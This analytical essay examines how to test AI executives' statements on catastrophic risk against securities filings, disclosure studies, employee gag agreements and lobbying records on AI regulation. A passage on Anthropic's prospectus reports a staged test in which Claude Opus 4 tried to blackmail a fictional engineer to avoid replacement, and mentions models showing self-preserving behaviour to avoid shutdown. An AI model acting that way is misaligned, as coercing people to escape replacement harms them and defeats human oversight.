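Suppose two coders read 100 statements by executives and mark each one as a warning about existential risk or not. Each marks 70 as warnings, and they agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, both would mark a statement as a warning 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and as not a warning 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

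Kappa's correction for chance agreement grows as the categories become more lopsided. If both coders had marked 90 of the 100 statements as warnings and still agreed on 80, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa would fall slightly below zero. Collections of executives' remarks are often lopsided like this because people mostly save the alarming ones. Including denials and evasions therefore also helps statistically, because without them nobody can tell whether the coders can recognise a warning.

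A low kappa usually means that the instructions were vague. One coder may have counted Nadella's "real problem" as a warning while the other took it for reassurance, and a written rule for conditional statements would resolve the disagreement. A high kappa shows only that the coders interpreted the statements the same way, and they can both be wrong if they worked from the same clipped quotation without the question it answered.

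## Company filings and what they leave out

A chief executive who exaggerates on a podcast rarely risks more than embarrassment. The same claim in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can lead to a lawsuit, so lawyers review the wording first. Semafor reports that Wilson Sonsini is working on Anthropic's share offering, and Cooley and Wachtell on OpenAI's. A filing therefore gives the company's position in words that lawyers chose. It may be more accurate than an interview, but it is weaker evidence of what any one executive believes.

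### What the law rewards

When a company first sells shares to the public, the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration document misstated a material fact, which is roughly one that a reasonable investor would think important. They can also sue if the document left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to show that anyone meant to deceive them.

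Once listed, a company must file an annual report called the 10-K. Its "Risk Factors" section must set out the most significant risks to the company or its securities (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). False or incomplete disclosure can bring SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. However, leaving something out is somewhat safer legally in an annual report than in a prospectus. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that shareholders can't use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission unless it makes something the company did say misleading.

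These rules encourage lawyers to write long lists of warnings. Nobody sues a company for warning of something that never happened, and courts are more lenient about an optimistic forecast when it comes with specific cautions. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although by then it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place. So when a company writes "could", it is worth checking whether the event has already happened.

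The rules also concern harm to investors, not harm to humanity. thezvi jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Investors can't profit from pricing extinction correctly, but they can price the lawsuits, new laws and lost customers that a smaller disaster would bring. This helps explain why Anthropic warns, in a passage that Boston 25 News quotes, that a serious accident at any AI company could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and a regulatory response that hurts Anthropic's business.

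### What listed companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), is the broadest check on what companies say about AI risk. The researchers belong to the MIT and Queensland group whose expert survey produced a 12% estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030. They sampled the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They checked 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, against MIT's list of 24 AI risks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

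The researchers searched the documents for 165 terms and found 7,085 passages. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to label the risks in each passage, and a human reviewer then decided, for each company and risk, whether the evidence counted as an acknowledgement. They also compared the model with human coders on a sample of 500 passages. Agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk at all ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a human, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of humans, so the model was at least as consistent as the people. If people often disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement, small differences between the percentages mean little.

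Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The published estimates imply that about 65 of the 100 smaller companies acknowledged none. Each smaller company represents nine, so an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged no AI risk ((32 + 9 × 65) ÷ 1,000), with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 70%.

The table shows the five risks that companies acknowledged most, the five that the experts expected to do the most severe harm by 2030, and AI misalignment, which means AI acting against the goals of its designers or users.

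| Risk | 100 largest companies | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | Among experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | No |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 10.6% | No |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
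| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | No |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Across the whole list, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts judged a risk and how many companies acknowledged it (ρ = −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.28). None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, the risk of racing to build AI at the expense of safety, in their documents. Several AI leaders bring up this risk when they explain why they can't slow down alone.

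Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public. That fits how securities law defines a risk. It also fits the prominence of discrimination in the filings, since a company could lose a discrimination lawsuit as soon as next year. None of the 24 categories is specifically about extinction, and the closest are misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

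Of 13 developers of general-purpose AI, a group that includes Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few companies, one more mention of misalignment would have raised that figure to 23%.

The 13 companies do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, because none of them had listed shares when the researchers drew the sample. SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June 2026, is also missing. The 15% figure therefore covers large listed companies that build general-purpose models, often alongside much bigger businesses, but not the laboratories whose leaders talk most about losing control of AI.

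The researchers also excluded model cards, the technical reports that developers publish with each new model, and transcripts of speeches and interviews unless the company had published them as its official position. A developer could describe misaligned behaviour at length in a model card, and its chief executive could discuss it on podcasts, but the researchers would still count the developer as silent. That was a reasonable choice for a study of corporate disclosure, but it means the 15% figure doesn't measure the share of developers that have ever admitted the problem.

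Among the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some measure against AI risk, but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk. At least three companies therefore described precautions without saying what risks they were meant to address.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 US annual reports (10-K filings) from over 7,000 companies for the years 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% to 43%, with most of the growth after 2022. The mentions were short, averaging 2.7 sentences per company in 2024. 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business.

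To see which risks companies meant, the researchers read 444 statements from 50 companies: the ten largest US technology firms, 20 firms chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI and mentioned it only as a risk. Legal risks and competition came up most often. The researchers also found that companies were paying more attention to wider harms such as cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures, though many of the statements were generic or included little about what the company was doing in response.

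The two studies count different risks, so their figures don't necessarily conflict. In the Maastricht study, 43% of US companies mentioned AI as a risk in 2024. In the MIT study, 38% of the world's largest 1,000 companies acknowledged an AI risk in early 2026. A retailer that warns investors that a rival might use AI better, or that a new AI law might cost it money, would count in the Maastricht figure. Neither warning would count in MIT's, because its list covers harms that AI does to people and society.

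The rise from 4% to 43% is also poor evidence of growing worry, since lawyers copying paragraphs on AI from competitors' filings could produce the same trend. ChatGPT appeared late in 2022, and the SEC repeatedly warned companies in this period about vague or exaggerated AI claims. Earlier research on cybersecurity, reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, found that companies wrote more about the risk after the SEC issued guidance, but scholars still dispute whether the disclosures improved.

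### Anthropic's prospectus and Amodei's speech

Anthropic has published a prospectus but, as far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It made the document public on 26 October and filed an amended version on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft and said it had not decided when to list. To read about xAI, investors have to look in the filings of its owner, SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked with OpenAI among Anthropic's rivals.

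Of Anthropic and OpenAI, only Anthropic has so far published a risk section that readers can compare with what its leader says. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company's conditional warning about existential risk from advanced AI "if not developed and deployed responsibly". The company adds that it tries to reduce such risks but can give "no assurance" of success. The passages that reporters have quoted give no probability or date for these risks.

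Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at about 25%, and in September he warned that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet might be only six to 12 months away. The closest statement in Anthropic's filing, as quoted by Boston 25 News, is that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

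thezvi objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only in the passive voice, as a concern that people have raised. The quotation in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* partly answers him. Anthropic writes there that the concerns have come from "within our organization" as well as from outside researchers and regulators. That is an admission about its own staff. It still leaves open whether the company, as a company, shares the concern.

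An alarmed company and a calm one would both write "could" in a prospectus. A percentage would lead people to ask how the company calculated it and who approved it, and no lawyer would want to defend the answer. The milder wording therefore doesn't show that Amodei exaggerates on stage or that Anthropic is hiding what he really thinks.

The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argued before the filing that extinction had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign a document. They did have to sign, but including a warning was legally safer than omitting it, because Amodei had spoken publicly about catastrophe for years and an omission would have given shareholders' lawyers an easy case.

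An extinction warning in a company's filing is weak evidence that its leaders fear extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company whose leaders fear extinction would include the warning with probability 0.99, and a company with the same public record whose leaders don't would include it with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so a reader who began at 50% would end at 51%. An omission would be much stronger evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 0.2, and would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 17%.

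A passage in a filing is better evidence of a company's concern if lawyers for an unconcerned company would have had less reason to write it. The summary of risks is one place to find such passages because space there is limited. SEC rules require a company whose risk section runs past 15 pages to summarize the principal risks in no more than two pages. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic wrote in its summary that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Only two of the 13 listed developers in the MIT study acknowledged misalignment anywhere in their documents. Part of the difference comes from the kind of document, because a company selling shares for the first time has far more reason to be exhaustive.

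Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reported. Outsiders can check this specific claim against what insurers offer, which they can't do with a sentence about existential risk.

Anthropic also lists its leaders' outspokenness as a business risk. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relies on Politico, the company wrote that its executives' positions and statements had already drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators. It named investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government purchasing and even visa decisions as possible consequences. Because the company presents the criticism as fact, this is fairly good evidence that speaking out has hurt it. But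 Anthropic's worst quarrel with the government began when it refused to let the Pentagon use its tools in certain offensive operations, so readers can't attribute the harm specifically to warnings about extinction.

News reports conflict on whether Anthropic's filing treats blackmail by its models as only a future risk, a distinction that matters because of the Facebook case. IBTimes UK says the warning about "behaviour resembling blackmail" concerns advanced future systems, not Claude today. IBTimes Australia, citing other reports, says the company acknowledges that some models have already shown "self-preserving" behaviour to avoid shutdown. In 2025 Anthropic published the results of a staged test in which Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who planned to replace it. A warning that treated such behaviour as purely hypothetical would leave out something the company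 knew had happened, though only in a test. The text of the filing would show which report is right, so any accusation of an omission here needs to quote it directly.

Anthropic's prospectus contrasts most sharply with what Amodei said on the day the shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message in which he promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." But as thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic rules out slowing down alone and says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also says it can't guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities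 to restrict.

A lawyer might reconcile the two by saying that the promise concerns Anthropic's own releases and the filing concerns the pace of the whole field. If they do conflict, the filing is the better guide to what shareholders can hold the company to, because courts usually treat a broad promise like Amodei's as "puffery", too vague for an investor to rely on. The promise is still useful as a record, because critics can quote it if Anthropic later releases a model that its own staff consider unready.

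The risk section can also help people suing the company for other reasons. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups alleges Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A warning that protects Anthropic against shareholders who say they weren't told about a risk may strengthen a claim that the company knew about it. The drafters had to weigh these two legal risks against each other, which is another reason not to treat their wording as a measure of how worried anyone at the company is.

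### When silence is informative

Most of the companies that Saeri and colleagues studied said nothing about the gravest risks. There is a respectable argument for reading that silence as an admission. In separate papers published in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a firm's silence reveals what it is withholding.

Suppose four firms have risks of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the worst, and each can prove its own number at no cost. Investors at first assume that any silent firm is average, with a risk of 2.5. Firms 1 and 2 are better than that, so they disclose. Only firms 3 and 4 could still be silent, so investors raise their guess to 3.5. Firm 3 is better than 3.5, so it discloses too. Firm 4 has nothing to gain by disclosing, but investors can now infer from its silence that its risk is 4.

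The argument works only if a firm can prove its number. A company can prove that it ran a test, that it had an accident or that an outside inspector has a desk in the building, but not that its chief executive puts the chance of extinction at 2% rather than 20%. If firms in the example could claim any number without proof, all four would claim to be a 1, and investors would ignore the claims and learn nothing from a firm's silence. In the model, every firm also wants to look as safe as possible. It is unclear which estimate a real company would want to claim, because a high one frightens some investors but may attract engineers who want to work on safety.

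The argument has a second requirement, which the accounting scholar Ronald Dye examined in 1985: outsiders must be sure that the firm knows its own risk. Take eight firms, two at each level of risk, and suppose that only one of each pair has ever measured it. The four ignorant firms have nothing to disclose. If the informed firms 1 and 2 speak up, six firms remain silent, with an average risk of

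(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.83

The informed firm with a risk of 3 now prefers to stay silent, because investors can't tell it apart from firms that don't know their risk and will assume it is a little safer than it is. In this example, the original result, in which only the informed firm with the worst risk stays silent, holds only if at most about a third of firms don't know their risk.

Dye's version describes most of the MIT sample well. A food manufacturer that doesn't mention misalignment has probably never assessed it. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for a company that trains its own general-purpose models and employs people to test them. Such a company's silence suggests only that it chose to leave the subject out of those documents, which is weak evidence of what its executives believe. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed the 2023 statement on extinction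 risk, so readers don't need to infer his concern from Alphabet's annual reports.

A company's silence is most informative when it stops disclosing something that it has regularly disclosed and could prove. Suppose a developer has published the results of the same weapons test for five models in a row, then releases the sixth without them. Everyone knows that the company can run the test and publish the results easily, so it would probably have published good ones. A reader should still ask whether the test has changed or a government has asked the company to keep the results secret, but this case is close to the one Grossman and Milgrom described.

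### Restraints and delays

Until 2024, many former OpenAI employees who wanted to speak about the company couldn't. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising it for the rest of their lives, and even from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, left without signing and expected to forfeit his.

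Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company papers, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but it doesn't prove that he knew what the clause said, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. It does make ignorance of the clause harder to excuse.

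Within days OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity and told them it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the promise was mutual. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting problems to regulators, which US law forbids. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to report such problems.

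Other AI companies besides OpenAI have used such terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in 2024 that some people had signed non-disparagement agreements with his company, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Meta did enforce its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. In March 2025 it used her severance agreement to persuade an arbitrator to stop her from promoting a memoir critical of the company. Her book is mostly not about AI, but the case would have shown AI researchers leaving Meta that the company was willing to enforce such agreements.

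These terms distort the record of what insiders thought. A collection of remarks by former OpenAI staff from before May 2024 overrepresents people who were content with the company or willing to give up a great deal of money. People under such an agreement are like the uninformed firms in Dye's model, because when some of the silent couldn't have spoken, silence from the others is harder to interpret.

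A company that stays silent for legal reasons can look as if it is hiding something. In October, when a Los Angeles Times columnist asked Anthropic about its prospectus, the company declined to comment and cited the quiet-period rules, which limit what a company may say while it is selling shares. Its June announcement of the draft was just as bare because it followed an SEC rule that lets a company announce a planned offering but restricts what the notice can contain. Such restrictions hold back good news as well as bad, and they end on a known date. If Anthropic still refused to discuss the same passages long after that date, the restrictions would no longer explain its silence.

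To show concealment, a critic has to establish that somebody at the company knew the fact, that it mattered to the people who weren't told, and that no rule or reasonable doubt explains the silence. If nobody knew, the fact will be missing from the company's internal records as well as its public ones. Outsiders can rarely see the internal records unless a court or a leak exposes them.

A company may also have told a regulator things it hasn't told the public. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which keeps the reports private, and the European Union imposes a similar duty for serious incidents. Saeri and colleagues reviewed these reporting channels as of August 2026 and found few others.

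The 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal raises these questions about OpenAI, because the company didn't tell the Australian government as soon as it learned of the breach. The delay alone doesn't establish the motive. An engineer may see an odd log entry days before anyone understands it, and a company that reports too early may have to retract what it said. The key date is when someone with the authority to notify the government understood what had happened. If the company was still working out the facts before then, that part of the delay was due to ignorance, even if it reflects badly on the company's monitoring. Taking a few more days for lawyers to check the wording is caution. If the company had the facts and the wording and still waited, the government has good reason to call the delay concealment.

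## Positions on regulation: testimony, consultations and lobbying

Executives often say that they support regulation, which is easier to check than a claim about what they fear. Legislators publish their bills, companies write to them about particular clauses, and lobbyists try to change the text before the vote. But readers need to know which regulation an executive means. Altman reversed his advice to Congress on licensing between 2023 and 2025, yet in either year he could have told an interviewer that he favoured sensible rules.

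### The parts of a position

Proposed rules differ most in the kind of regulation they use. A licensing requirement lets a government refuse permission to build or release a model. Mandatory testing gives officials information about the model but, on its own, no power to stop it. Auditors check whether a company has followed the law or its own safety plan. A transparency law requires the company to publish that plan and its test results, and a liability law lets victims or the state sue when something goes wrong. An executive who wants only transparency can truthfully claim to support regulation while opposing licensing.

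The level of government matters too, because a company may support a federal rule and oppose the same rule in California. Whether the measure is a binding law or a voluntary promise also matters, as does whether a duty applies before a model's release or only after it has done harm. A company may endorse a bill before the vote, when its support could help, or afterwards. It can also endorse a bill once lawmakers have removed the part that would have burdened it most.

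The table applies these distinctions to five companies. It uses their own letters and policy papers where possible, and otherwise the evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026. "None listed" means the institute recorded no position.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments backed | Federal testing, yearly audits, transparency, incident reports | Transparency, incident reports, yearly audits | Rules on particular uses of AI | None listed | None listed, but Musk backed a California safety bill |
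| Instruments resisted | Government approval before release | Penalties before any harm | Strict duties on general-purpose models | Risk assessment before release | None listed |
| Level | Federal, with matching state laws until then | Federal, with state laws until then | Federal | Federal | None listed |
| Binding or voluntary | Voluntary in 2025, binding in 2026 | Binding | No binding safety law endorsed | No binding safety law endorsed | Only Musk's support for the California bill |
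| When the duty applies | Before release, without a veto | Disclosure before release, penalties after harm | When someone puts a model to a particular use | None listed | None listed |
| Changes sought | Federal law to override state laws on the same risks | Narrower enforcement, no new state agency | EU duties to fall on specific applications | EU exemptions for open models | None listed |

Google's column is the most likely to be out of date, because Hassabis published a paper on international standards in July 2026, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

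### OpenAI from 2022 to 2026

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. The proposal was demanding, since the rules would be binding, national and enforceable before release, but OpenAI risked little by suggesting it because it was only an idea.

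In Europe, OpenAI faced a draft law, the EU's AI Act, which puts heavy duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI lobbied in 2023 to spare general-purpose models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses, but 2023 is when Time published OpenAI's lobbying paper. OpenAI had sent it to European officials in September 2022, before releasing GPT-4 and eight months before the Senate hearing. Altman may have changed his mind between the paper and the hearing. The positions are also compatible in principle, because the EU's category depended on how people would use a system and Altman's proposed licence on what the system could do. But later in May 2023 he told reporters that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, a remark he withdrew within days.

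California's SB 1047 tested whether OpenAI would accept a binding safety law in its home state. The 2024 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued them for violations. The bill didn't require a licence, so in that respect it was less strict than what Altman had proposed to Congress.

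OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. According to the institute's summary, the company objected that outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. In the letter itself, Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued mainly that such rules should be federal. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that Kwon had not criticised any of its provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

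If OpenAI's real objection was to the level of government, it should have asked for federal rules of similar strength when the new Trump administration invited advice on AI policy in March 2025. Instead, Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" and relief from "overly burdensome state laws", as Fortune (2025) reported. Axios (2025) observed that the leading companies had moved from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. In May 2025, Altman warned senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". This is the only flat contradiction in the sequence, because a licence is a form of government approval.

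That August, while California was considering a milder bill called SB 53, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom asking him to align the state's rules with national and global standards. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Sources disagree about OpenAI's position on it. The Future of Life Institute lists no public stance, while Gizmodo reports that OpenAI "ultimately endorsed" the law, and Lehane now counts it among those OpenAI "has supported". An endorsement made after the governor signed the law can't have helped it pass, so unless OpenAI can produce one from before the vote, a careful record should say that it claimed support afterwards.

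By 2026 Lehane had a new strategy, which he called "reverse federalism". Several large states would pass matching laws, and Congress would then copy them. Politico described the aim as getting states to pass safety laws "that the industry can live with". The main example is Illinois's SB 315, which goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI endorsed the bill before it became law. In an opinion article for the Daily Herald, the company praised the audits and said it had worked with Illinois policymakers "as the bill took shape".

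This endorsement is the best evidence in the sequence that OpenAI will accept a binding duty, since the law applies to OpenAI and the company backed it while its support could still affect the outcome. It also weakens OpenAI's argument against SB 1047 that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. Either OpenAI had changed its mind about state laws, or it objected to them less when it had helped to shape them.

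OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), a blueprint for federal law, gives the most detail about what the company wants. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release. Developers would have to undergo yearly audits, report incidents, meet security requirements for their models and protect whistleblowers, and they would get no blanket exemption from liability. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

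The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought OpenAI's blueprint exceeded expectations "a lot". The Institute for Security and Technology's markup of it, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is less enthusiastic. It notes that the testing requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with every release, and that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", a term several of the duties depend on.

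On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls this a reversal. It did reverse the voluntary approach of March 2025, but it did not bring back the licence proposed in 2023. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the requests, but the blueprint Lehane refers to would not let anyone in government block a model's deployment.

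In the same post, Lehane endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Newsom signed two of them the same day. One, SB 813, sets up a process for designating independent bodies to assess AI risks, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the law doesn't itself require developers to hire them. The other, AB 1405, requires auditors to register, and its main rule takes effect in 2029. OpenAI gave up much less with these endorsements than with the one in Illinois.

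The company's 2026 documents do show its position changing, though. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "policy creep" and said that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Eight weeks later, in September, he still preferred federal assessments but accepted California's as a start. All these documents state the company's position, so readers shouldn't quote them as Altman's words.

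### Anthropic and the bills it changed

Anthropic's statements on SB 1047 also need close reading. In July 2024 the company told California legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency and sharply limit the state's power to punish a developer before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The Future of Life Institute fairly calls this "cautious support".

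Amodei did roughly what Anthropic had said it would do, and his letter helped the bill. But the amendments didn't fit well with his fears, because penalties that apply only after harm can deter a company from causing an accident it would survive but are of little use against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the law should let developers choose their own and punish bad results. That is a serious argument about a young technology, but it would also have appealed to a company that didn't want officials supervising its work.

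A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, calling it a "trust-but-verify" approach, several days before the legislature's final vote, which was early enough to help the bill's supporters. But Anthropic said the law would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. A law that makes everyone publish a safety plan requires the least change from a company that already publishes one, and it stops rivals from saving money by not having one. An executive could support such a law out of fear, commercial interest or both. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 315 is somewhat stronger evidence of concern about risk, because that law requires outsiders to check on the company every year.

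Amodei objected to removing state AI rules with nothing to replace them, but he did not reject preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same matter. In 2025 he opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and wrote in the New York Times that June that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede state laws. In September, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level". The institute describes this as a departure from the company's earlier stance, but it seems consistent with what Amodei wrote in June.

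On paper, OpenAI's 2026 blueprint also puts a federal framework first, with preemption once it is in place, so the two companies' formal positions are closer than their reputations suggest. The remaining question is timing, because under OpenAI's plan mandatory testing would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and staff, which could take years. If Congress overrode state laws on the day the act passed, developers might face less scrutiny until testing began than they do now.

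### Associations and political committees

Much lobbying produces no letter signed by a company. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influenced policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's influence on academics and nine its management of information. The experts worried mainly that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

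The researchers published these 17 people's answers before any state laws on frontier AI or the industry's large political committees existed, so the answers describe an earlier period. They also record perceptions, which can't show how much any company changed a law. But they do explain why a collection of official positions will miss a lot.

Trade associations are the easiest of the hidden channels to observe. The table shows positions on the main laws, and almost every entry for Google and Meta on a state law after 2024 is a trade association's position.

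| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Sought lighter duties on general models | None listed | Sought lighter duties on general models | Sought lighter duties and open-source exemptions | None listed |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported |
| California SB 53, 2025 | None listed at the time, later claimed support | Endorsed | Association opposed | None listed | None listed |
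| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | None listed at the time, later claimed support | None listed | Associations opposed | Associations opposed | None listed |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Association opposed | Association opposed | None listed |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Supported | Opposed without a federal standard | Sought federal leadership | Supported | None listed |

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed SB 315, counts both Google and Meta as members. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast people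 would adopt AI.

An association's letter doesn't show what each member thinks. Members pay dues for help on many subjects, and one that disagrees about a single bill may keep quiet. An executive may also prefer to let the association take the blame for a position that would embarrass the company. Since readers can't tell from the letter alone which is the case, they can conclude that Meta belongs to an association that opposed SB 315, but not that Zuckerberg opposed the bill.

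Attributing a proxy group's position to an executive requires a close link between the two. The attribution is fair if the executive founded or directs the group, knowingly paid for the campaign in question, or has made the same argument in public. If a reporter asks the executive directly about the position and the executive refuses to disown it, the attribution is more plausible but still not certain.

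Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz founded Leading the Future, a network of political committees that has raised over $125 million since mid-2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the group opposes "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release and liability requirements, and by May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million on candidates from both parties who want a national framework. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

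Readers can reasonably hold Brockman responsible for the group's declared aims. Lehane says that OpenAI does not directly fund any super PAC, the type of committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. If so, the spending isn't OpenAI's, and it would be wrong to attribute it to Altman because a colleague is involved. Lehane's statement does not rule out indirect funding, however, and Brockman's wealth comes largely from OpenAI. It is still awkward for the company that its president's committee campaigns against mandatory testing and the sponsor of the RAISE Act, because OpenAI asks Congress to require testing before release and says it supported the act.

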